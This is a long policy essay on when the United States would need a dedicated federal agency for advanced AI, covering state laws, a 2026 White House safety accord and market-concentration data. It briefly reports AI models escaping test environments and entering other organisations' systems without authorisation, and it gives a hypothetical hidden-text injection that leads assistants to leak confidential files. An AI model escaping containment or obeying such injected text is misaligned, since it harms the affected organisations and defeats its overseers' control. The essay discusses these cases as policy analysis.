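# When the United States Would Need a Dedicated Federal Agency for Advanced AI

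## How the United States oversees advanced AI today

The United States has no federal agency dedicated to regulating advanced artificial intelligence, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are subject to general law and a few state statutes, and have made voluntary commitments at the White House. Whether they also need a dedicated regulator is still debated in Washington. Many supporters of one make their support conditional, arguing that a separate agency is worth its cost if a handful of companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, or if organisations across the economy rely on the same few models.

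### What a federal agency does

Congress creates a regulatory agency by statute, and the statute sets the limits of its power. Most regulatory agencies have three tools: rulemaking, adjudication and enforcement. In rulemaking, the agency publishes a draft requirement, takes and responds to public comments, and issues a final rule that binds everyone it covers. In adjudication, it decides a single case, such as whether one company's drug is safe enough to sell. In enforcement, it carries out inspections, demands documents, imposes fines and files lawsuits. A government office without a statute granting these powers can still do useful work by testing products, publishing advice and asking for cooperation, but companies can legally refuse to cooperate.

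An executive order cannot substitute for the missing statute, because it directs federal departments and reaches private companies only where Congress has already given those departments some power over them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety reached AI developers by using an information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act of 1950. A later president can also revoke an executive order, as President Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

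The FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration are sector regulators. Each is responsible for one field, whatever technology is used in it, so when a company sells hospitals an AI program that reads scans, the FDA treats the program as a medical device. A technology regulator oversees one technology across different fields. The closest American example is probably the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates power reactors, radioactive sources in cancer clinics and the radioactive gauges that oil crews lower into wells. A dedicated AI agency would be a technology regulator, overseeing the model itself more than any one product that contains it.

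### The models in question

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many different products and organisations build on. For example, Duolingo, Morgan Stanley and Be My Eyes all built products on OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, without having to train their own models. Duolingo made a language tutor, Morgan Stanley made a research tool for its financial advisers, and Be My Eyes made an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

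A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and the companies that train them are frontier developers. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. Anthropic's newest Claude models are among those at the frontier in late 2026. Any law about frontier models therefore has to apply to a group that changes every few months.

Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, outside the developer's control. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. A developer can fix or switch off a faulty model that it hosts itself, but Z.ai cannot recall copies of GLM-5.2 that other people have already downloaded.

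### State statutes and the federal response to them

Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates how companies develop or use AI, as NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported in October. It has passed narrower laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which addresses sexual deepfakes, but no federal law specifically addresses frontier models. The closest thing to a federal AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order the developers to change anything.

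The statutes on frontier models are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety practices and test results, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to impose safety, transparency and reporting duties from 1 January 2027. In September 2026, California also enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

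The Trump administration objects to this patchwork. In December 2025 the president signed an order that tells federal agencies to identify state AI laws at odds with national policy, challenge them in court and make some federal funding depend on how states act. It exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own purchasing. The order cannot by itself preempt state laws, meaning displace them with federal law. That requires an act of Congress or a rule authorised by one, and earlier in 2025 the Senate had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026 the White House (2026) sent Congress legislative recommendations, titled National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which remain a proposal. Frontier developers therefore face binding duties in California, and soon in New York, while the federal government contests the states'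 role without having imposed duties of its own.

### Voluntary review before release

The federal government's main offer to developers is a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, set up by a June 2026 order on AI innovation and security. A developer may submit a new model, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may also give the government exclusive access to the model for up to thirty days before wider release.

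Thirty days with an unreleased model could let agencies patch their own systems before a new hacking capability reaches the public. But a developer that wants to release quickly can skip the framework. And because the benchmarks are secret, outsiders cannot tell what threshold makes a model covered, or check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

CAISI handles the unclassified side. NIST, the standards institute that houses it, lists its duties under the office's current name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so one small staff both examines the industry's products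 and advocates for the industry abroad. By June 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed review agreements with the office. The Commerce Department used a binding power that month to require export licences for certain Anthropic models, but that power comes from export law and barely applies to a model that stays in the country.

### The White House accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI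 CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The administration's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips on which most of the others train their models. The text fills a single page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

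1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they bring up.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
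4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The design is close to the way listed companies check their accounts. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bar an accountant who approves bad accounts from auditing listed companies, and it can sue the company. No federal body has similar power over someone who approves a bad AI model.

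The accord also carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and described the sanction as commercial, saying that the companies themselves are at stake if something goes wrong and that they will police each other. At the same press conference, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a statement of principles and voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A broken promise could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises clients to think carefully before they make voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

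It is unclear how much the accord adds to what companies were already doing. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration that they would carry out internal and external security testing. The newer element is the chain from the controls through the auditors to the board. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing and pointed to the hacking incidents, whose consequences will grow as the models improve.

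The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The text is compatible with both readings, since it says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress did so, somebody would have to write the detailed rules, approve the auditors and punish companies that ignored the rules, and CAISI has no authority to do any of this.

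### The task force under Jay Clayton

On the day of the signing, Trump also talked about creating a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety and appointing a new official to lead the work. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed among its members FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also named Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

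Its name follows a change in official vocabulary. Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which is also why CAISI is now formally CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In federal documents from late 2026, the term therefore just means artificial intelligence, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability.

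Unlike the SEC, which Clayton once chaired, the task force does not have a regulator's full powers. Trump gave it the job of coordinating the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and of keeping the United States in the lead. It can make recommendations, but it cannot issue rules or fine developers. Its members can still use the powers of their own posts, which are substantial in the case of Ferguson's FTC. Clayton has called AI a "national security issue" and argued against pausing its development, so the task force seems unlikely to push for strict controls.

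### A new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44 in a count the law firm WilmerHale published two weeks after the election, when a few seats were still open. The firm expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas early in the year. It also expects lawmakers to ask how changes to CAISI's name, leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

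A majority is enough to hold hearings, but creating an agency requires a statute. Several bills on AI oversight are already before Congress. Such a bill would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. President Trump, who promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, would then have to sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 House members and 67 senators. Democrats would fall well short of all these numbers even if they won every open seat. An agency could therefore be created before 2029 only with substantial Republican support, and probably only with Trump's.

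That could happen quickly after a bad enough accident, and legislators who write a statute within weeks of one seldom have time to work out its purpose. It is therefore better to decide beforehand what conditions would justify a separate federal agency for advanced AI.

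## Why the case for an agency depends on how AI is built and used

The conditional argument for an AI agency is about who has the knowledge to find a fault in an AI system and the authority to get it fixed. It runs in five steps:

1. A new agency is worth its cost only if it would have knowledge or authority that no existing body has.
2. If AI consists of many separate tools, each built for one job, then judging a tool mostly takes knowledge of the job. The FDA's doctors know what a missed tumour costs, and bank examiners know what an unfair loan refusal looks like.
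3. If a few general models lie beneath all these uses, many of the important faults arise while the developer trains the model, before any hospital or bank has touched it. Finding and fixing them takes knowledge of models.
4. Sector regulators have little of that knowledge. Their authority also generally stops at the firms and products in their own field, so it leaves out a developer that sells a general model to everyone.
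5. A separate agency would therefore mostly duplicate existing work if AI is a collection of tools, and would fill a gap if AI is a few shared models.

If a bank trains a program on its own loan records and the program learns to treat an applicant's ZIP code as a stand-in for race, a bank examiner can discover this from the pattern of refusals and tell the bank to stop. But the bank, a hospital and an airline might all use assistants built on the same foundation model, and a line of hidden text in a document might cause any of these assistants to disclose confidential files. The bank examiner and health officials would each see a different leak and could tell the firms they oversee to switch the assistant off, but neither could make the developer retrain the model.

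AI in late 2026 fits both descriptions, since companies still sell programs trained for a single task alongside general models that can do many of the same tasks. The argument can hold even if some AI doesn't come from a few shared models, as long as the faults in those models are serious enough to justify an agency. The FTC is an exception to the fourth step, because its power over deceptive companies extends to model developers.

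### Where the argument came from

The earliest proposals rested on a shortage of engineers in government and had little to do with shared models. After Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own, Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The department's road safety agency lacked the expertise and had to ask NASA, whose engineers cleared Toyota's electronics in February 2011. Brookings' *The case for a federal robotics commission* (2014), by the law professor Ryan Calo, argued that the government could not keep borrowing NASA's engineers as cars, drones and trading programs grew more complex. By then, Nevada had been forced to repeal part of its 2011 law on driverless cars because its definition of an autonomous vehicle also covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems.

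Calo wanted a small commission of engineers and lawyers to advise other agencies, legislators and courts, and thought it much too early for an enforcement agency. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that such a body would remain advisory. Calo had allowed for this, describing the commission as something that could eventually grow into a regulator. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, extended the idea to AI in general. They found that the government had little expertise overall and that it was scattered across agencies, although they thought some scattering was useful because so many agencies deal with AI. The case for an advisory body like this holds as long as different agencies keep running into similar technical questions, even if thousands of companies build AI and no two customers use the same system.

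In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) introduced the idea that one system might be used in many fields, and proposed a federal agency that could require approval before the most dangerous algorithms went on sale. Tutt expected that the same machine-learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and that IBM's Watson might advise both doctors and financiers. With separate regulators, the same algorithm could face different rules in a car and a drone, and what one agency learned would not readily reach the others. This was still a forecast in 2017, but by 2023 products as different as Duolingo's and Morgan Stanley's ran on GPT-4.

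*Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* (Brookings, 2021), by the economist Anton Korinek, proposed an AI Control Council that would divide the work with existing agencies. The council would only advise where a sector regulator already exists, as with crashes of self-driving cars. It would step in itself where an AI system has effects that no agency covers or that cut across several. For example, it would work with the SEC to investigate a social network that shows stockbrokers gloomy posts to move the market. Korinek also suggested choosing which systems to oversee by the computing power they use and the number of people they reach. Those criteria come close to the two conditions, since computing power is a rough guide to which systems are at the frontier and reach is a rough guide to dependence.

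The debate about concentration grew out of a more basic worry about whether anyone could regulate AI at all. The dangerous industries of the twentieth century needed reactors, factories and large workforces, so officials could easily tell who was responsible and where to find them. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, pointed out that people could write AI software in a dorm room, using parts that strangers had written on another continent. On a single day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. Some of their profiles gave no hint of where they lived, so a regulator would have struggled even to list whom to inspect.

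Scherer nevertheless thought regulation feasible, because large companies were entering the field. Google, for example, had bought the British AI company DeepMind in January 2014 for $500 million. If computing power proved crucial, Scherer reasoned, governments and large corporations might for many years be the only ones able to build the strongest systems, and regulators and courts could easily identify them. Scherer proposed an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be liable for any harm these caused, even if they had not been negligent.

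Seven years later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that few companies would have the resources to train "the true frontier models". He therefore asked for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors", according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). Asked what to do first, he proposed a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators at the hearing who supported a federal AI agency: the Democrats Durbin, Welch and Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Asking to be regulated was unusual for a company, and it immediately raised suspicions of regulatory capture, meaning that the agency would come to serve the industry instead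 of the public.

By then there was also a rival plan in Washington for a "digital regulator" to supervise online platforms, and people often confused it with the proposed AI agency. MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, separated the two a week before the hearing. A digital regulator would oversee competition, privacy and harmful content in named industries, such as social media, search engines and online marketplaces. Like other sector regulators, it would handle AI when companies in its sector use it. An agency for general-purpose AI would need great skill in machine learning but no special knowledge of any one business. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, a commentary from the same year, called for a single agency to do both jobs, partly because many of the same companies lead in both fields. But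 few people can judge both whether a marketplace is cheating its sellers and whether a model will help someone build a weapon. MacCarthy's division therefore seems better, though it leaves open whether an agency for general-purpose AI should exist.

### The objection from general-purpose technology

Opponents answer that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the United States does not regulate such technologies in themselves. At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for rules on specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. Software, computers and consumer electronics have never had their own regulator. Courts, consumer protection law, competition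 and rules for particular applications, such as medical devices, have governed them instead.

R Street accepts that specialisation can justify an agency, and asks supporters of an AI agency to point to "an unsatisfied need for unique expertise". It grants that AI has a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it in one place may help. But deciding whether and how to regulate a use takes policy expertise, and the risks of AI in policing have little in common with those in music. Dozens of agencies already have that expertise. An agency with jurisdiction over every use of AI would have to rebuild all of it, and would become what R Street calls "a shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

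This argument is strong against an agency that would oversee every use of AI, but much weaker against one that would oversee only models. R Street concedes the technical core that such an agency would need, and the agency could leave hiring, lending and policing to the bodies that handle them now. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, makes a related reply in *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024). It argues that regulating by use worked when nearly every AI system did one thing, but that general models can be misused in many fields at once, improve very fast and might evade human control. No sector regulator has the job of watching for models that evade human control. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) likewise treat AI's broader risks as a subject for law, separate from the risks of particular applications.

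The historical claim also has an exception in electricity, which Brundage and Bryson chose as their comparison for AI. Electricity is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, yet it has a federal regulator. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the transmission of power between states and its wholesale price. It does not regulate toasters, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission covers, or factory wiring, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration covers. When Congress extended federal control over interstate power in 1935, a handful of holding companies controlled most of the private industry, and businesses of every kind depended on the supply. Both conditions therefore held, and Congress regulated the supply while leaving most of the uses to others.

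The comparison is limited because Congress was worried mainly about prices and financial abuses, and because engineers can specify safe wiring far more exactly than anyone can yet specify a safe model. A model is also harder to separate from its uses. An answer about how a virus spreads helps a vaccine laboratory and might help a terrorist, so an agency that looks only at the model will keep having to judge who will use it and for what. This part of R Street's objection still holds, and it is a reason to confine a model agency to dangers that a model poses wherever it is used, such as an ability to break into computer systems, and to exclude faults that depend on the setting, such as unfair loan refusals.

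### What each combination of conditions calls for

Concentrated development of the most capable systems and common dependence on them can each occur without the other. This gives four possible situations, and each calls for a different arrangement.

| | Organisations across the economy rely on the same few models | Organisations rely on many different models |
|---|---|---|
| **A few organisations build nearly all of the most capable systems** | A dedicated agency with authority over developers, working alongside sector regulators | A narrow regulator for frontier developers, limited to dangers from the models themselves; sector regulators handle the uses |
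| **Many organisations can build them, or anyone can modify and run them** | A technical body that tests the shared models and warns users; sector regulators make their firms act on the warnings | Sector regulators, with a shared pool of engineers to advise them |

The case for a dedicated agency is easiest to make when many sectors use AI from the same few companies. A single order to one company could then fix a fault in hospitals, banks and airlines at once, while a dozen sector regulators would each address only the fault's effects in their own sector.

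In the top right, a fault in one model would not spread far, because hospitals and banks would be running smaller models from many suppliers. But a frontier model can do harm before anyone depends on it. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems did so during tests. So it matters a great deal when a regulator's authority begins. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a student proposal from Dartmouth by Verma, Salha and colleagues, would have an agency certify AI systems before deployment and leave development unregulated. That would protect research from delay, but the agency would have no authority over a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test.

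The bottom right is close to the world Calo described in 2014, and R Street's position is most convincing there. Britain took a similar approach in a 2023 white paper. According to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, the government asked existing regulators to apply common principles, such as safety, fairness and redress, and ruled out a new agency to regulate AI as such.

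The bottom-left case is awkward because everyone relies on the same few models, but the models are open-weight, so holding their developers responsible may not fix a failure. Suppose that American hospitals, banks and water companies had all built on a model like Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and someone discovered the hidden-text trick. Z.ai could publish a corrected version but could not install it on other people's machines, and a Washington agency would have little means of making a Chinese company produce one. Many of the copies would also be modified versions, on which the correction might not work. An agency designed to give orders to developers could therefore do little about the failure, even though all of these organizations would share it.

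Something similar happened with ordinary software in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that volunteers maintain and that a great many companies had built into their products. The federal government focused on getting users to fix it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian federal agencies to patch or disconnect affected systems, and the FTC warned companies that it might take legal action if they left the flaw open. The same approach could work for open-weight models, and the government could also act through the cloud companies that host them. This would be slower than an order to one developer and would depend on somebody producing a patch. The Log4j volunteers did that within days, but retraining a large model takes far more money and skill. An agency could do more before the weights are published, but only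 with developers under American jurisdiction.

### Whether the conditions are necessary or sufficient

A few companies' control of a market doesn't by itself justify an agency, and neither does common dependence on harmless software. Three companies make nearly all the world's game consoles, but no one proposes a federal agency for consoles, because a faulty one does little harm. In Calo's example of common software, Microsoft Word freezes and destroys an important paper. The customer generally cannot sue, because the law limits claims for purely economic losses, and the country has accepted that. The same rule would not protect a company whose software glitch injured someone.

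So the severity of possible harm has to come into the argument separately. Tutt wrote that most machine-learning algorithms, including those that guess which film or brand of soap a customer will like, are no cause for concern, and proposed requiring approval before sale only for complex and dangerous ones. Tutt's reasons for a central agency were that outsiders cannot judge complex algorithms without expert help, that responsibility for harm is hard to trace, and that the harm can be unusually grave, as in surgery or running a power grid. None of these reasons depends on how many developers there are.

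The case for an agency also requires a gap in existing law. Tutt borrowed a test for such a gap from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, whose article *Making Credit Safer* argued for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They said that bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little motivation, while the FTC had the motivation but lacked the authority. If an existing agency has both the authority and the motivation to regulate frontier models, a new one is redundant. Even if there is a gap, Congress could fill it by giving CAISI binding powers instead of creating a new agency.

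Concentration is not a necessary condition for every federal regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses hundreds of thousands of pilots, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps track of radioactive gauges in the oil fields. Dispersal makes this work more expensive without removing the reason for it. But pilots need airports and gauges are physical objects, whereas software leaves much less for an inspector to find. If anyone could use a laptop to train a model that would design a dangerous virus, the federal government would have strong reason to act, but an agency for AI developers would be nearly useless. The government would do better to regulate something the virus-maker still has to buy, such as synthetic DNA.

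Many supporters' claim that either concentrated development or common dependence is enough to justify an agency is therefore too simple. Severe harm and a gap in the law justify federal action. Concentrated development makes it practical to regulate the developers, and common dependence is a reason to give that work to one agency instead of a dozen. If only common dependence holds, Congress could create an agency with broad powers over developers that still cannot regulate the models everyone uses.

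## Judging whether development is concentrated

The first condition holds when a few organisations build nearly all of the most capable systems. A regulator can check this by counting the developers at the frontier, comparing their shares of computing power and of sales, and measuring how many months everyone else lags behind. These measures give different answers, and the regulator should probably care most about the count and the lag, because they determine how many companies it would have to watch and how long a dangerous new capability stays with those companies.

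### Counting the developers

The number of leading developers depends on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still count. Interconnects, a newsletter on open-weight models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, whose weights are not released. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, names five developers with the most computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch also treats the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive, although they have fewer chips. A cut-off of about six months behind the best model would add Chinese companies such as Z.ai.

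Even a dozen developers would be few for a federal agency to supervise, given that the SEC oversees thousands of listed companies. The number of developers could double or triple and supervision would still be practical. Developers outside American jurisdiction and models that anyone can download are much harder to deal with.

### The concentration index and what it gives for AI

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which for 3,000 is about 3.3.

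Under the merger guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department adopted in December 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. The threshold had been 2,500 since 2010, and *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) describes the change as a return to the level used before then. The Trump administration kept the guidelines, and Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines* reports that FTC chairman Ferguson rejected calls to replace them.

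Under the guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. A merger that turned six equal companies into five could meet that test, as ION Analytics noted, because it would raise the index from 1,667 to about 2,222. But market shares alone seldom decide even a merger case. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* made this point in criticizing the draft guidelines. No rule connects an index of 1,800 with the need for a regulator, so it's best to use that number only as a reference point.

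Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates how much businesses pay to connect their own software to AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic received 55% of that spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Squaring these shares and adding them gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,067 (3,025 + 961 + 81), about the same as a market with two and a half equal sellers. The remaining 5% could add at most 25 points. A year earlier, the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, and the index was at least 2,770.

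Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and drew on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found a different leader. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reported that OpenAI had about 56% of spending in that survey, and that the executives expected 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google in 2026. The expected shares would give an index of at least 3,457. Despite the different leaders, the shares from both surveys put the index far above 1,800 and above the old threshold of 2,500. Epoch AI agrees with Menlo's ranking of the three companies but does not take the exact shares at face value, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

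The definition of the market matters more than the choice of survey. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion at the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. It also cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. These figures give Anthropic about 37% of the industry's revenue and OpenAI about 23%, which together add roughly 1,900 points to the index. Other sellers would add a little, but the two companies' contribution is probably overstated, because the industry has grown since June and because Anthropic counts the full price of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, whereas OpenAI counts only its own cut. The index for this wider market is therefore close to the threshold, not far above it.

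### Shares of computing power

Developers train and run frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, so computing power is a rough guide to who could build the next frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures each company's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index among these five is about 2,220.

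Any five companies would score at least 2,000, so this number is less informative than it looks. The estimates are more useful for showing how evenly chips are divided among the five. OpenAI has less than three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may well be ahead of OpenAI.

| What the shares measure | Largest shares (%) | Index | Source |
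|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on access to models, September 2026 | Anthropic 55, OpenAI 31, Google 9 | at least 4,067 | Menlo Ventures |
| The same, a year earlier | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | at least 2,770 | Menlo Ventures |
| Executives' forecast of spending in 2026 | OpenAI 53, Anthropic 18, Google 18 | at least 3,457 | The Decoder |
| Revenue of the generative AI industry, mid-2026 | Anthropic 37, OpenAI 23 | roughly 1,900 | You and Bye |
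| Computing power of five US developers, December 2025 | OpenAI 28, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16, SpaceXAI 10 | about 2,220 | Epoch AI |
| American businesses' spending on open-weight models, September 2026 | Kimi 61, DeepSeek 15, GLM 11, Llama 7, Qwen 3 | at least 4,125 | 岳 |

Frontier developers hold a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used less than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of the rest does other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook. The five developers hold about 38% of all 16 million and contribute only about 325 points to the index. A rich newcomer could therefore hope to rent enough chips to compete, although Epoch expects that the top labs may take a much larger share within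 a few years.

A new AI developer would have few companies to rent computing power from. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership of the chips is thus more concentrated than their use by developers.

### Why concentrated sales need not mean concentrated capability

Google received only 9% of the spending in Menlo's estimate but had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025. A company that can build a frontier model may still sell little, because customers who want the best model will pay for a small advantage. Sales can therefore be very lopsided even when several developers are only months apart.

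Data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, suggest that many buyers treat the leading developers as alternatives. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026) reports that 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while only 56.8% paid for any AI. So at least 28.6% paid both, which is half of the businesses that paid for AI. Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the two developers' revenues from Ramp customers, so a few hundred purchasing decisions might noticeably change the market shares. SpaceXAI's reach rose from 4.1% to 6.3% of businesses in one month.

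Spending also understates the use of cheap models. Open-weight models handled 19% of the text that American businesses processed with AI but received only 4% of the money. The difference in price is enough to explain this. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and average prices per million tokens are 13 cents for open models and 70 cents for closed ones. At those prices, open models with 19% of the tokens would receive about 4% of the spending. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers may not appear in these figures.

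Sales figures can also hide concentration, because a hundred companies might sell assistants that all run on one developer's model. And a model still in testing has no sales, even if it can already do harm. An agency that used market share to decide whom to supervise could miss a developer with a very capable model and no customers.

### The economics of concentration

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) is the most thorough early explanation of why this market would concentrate. It is by Vipra and Korinek, the economist who had proposed the AI Control Council. They argued that training a model is a large fixed cost, while serving one more user costs very little. The average cost per user therefore falls as a developer grows, and a large developer can undercut a small one. Chips, data and researchers are all scarce, and a company that already has them can make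 several models more cheaply than several companies can make one each.

Vipra and Korinek also expected vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. A cloud company can buy a stake in a model developer, and a developer can sell applications that compete with its own customers' products. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition among less capable models. They recommended keeping the market open to newcomers and holding the leading developers to quality standards, including safety, much as governments do with public utilities.

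Three years later, the fixed costs have grown more than most people expected. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Talent is scarce too. In 2025, Meta spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

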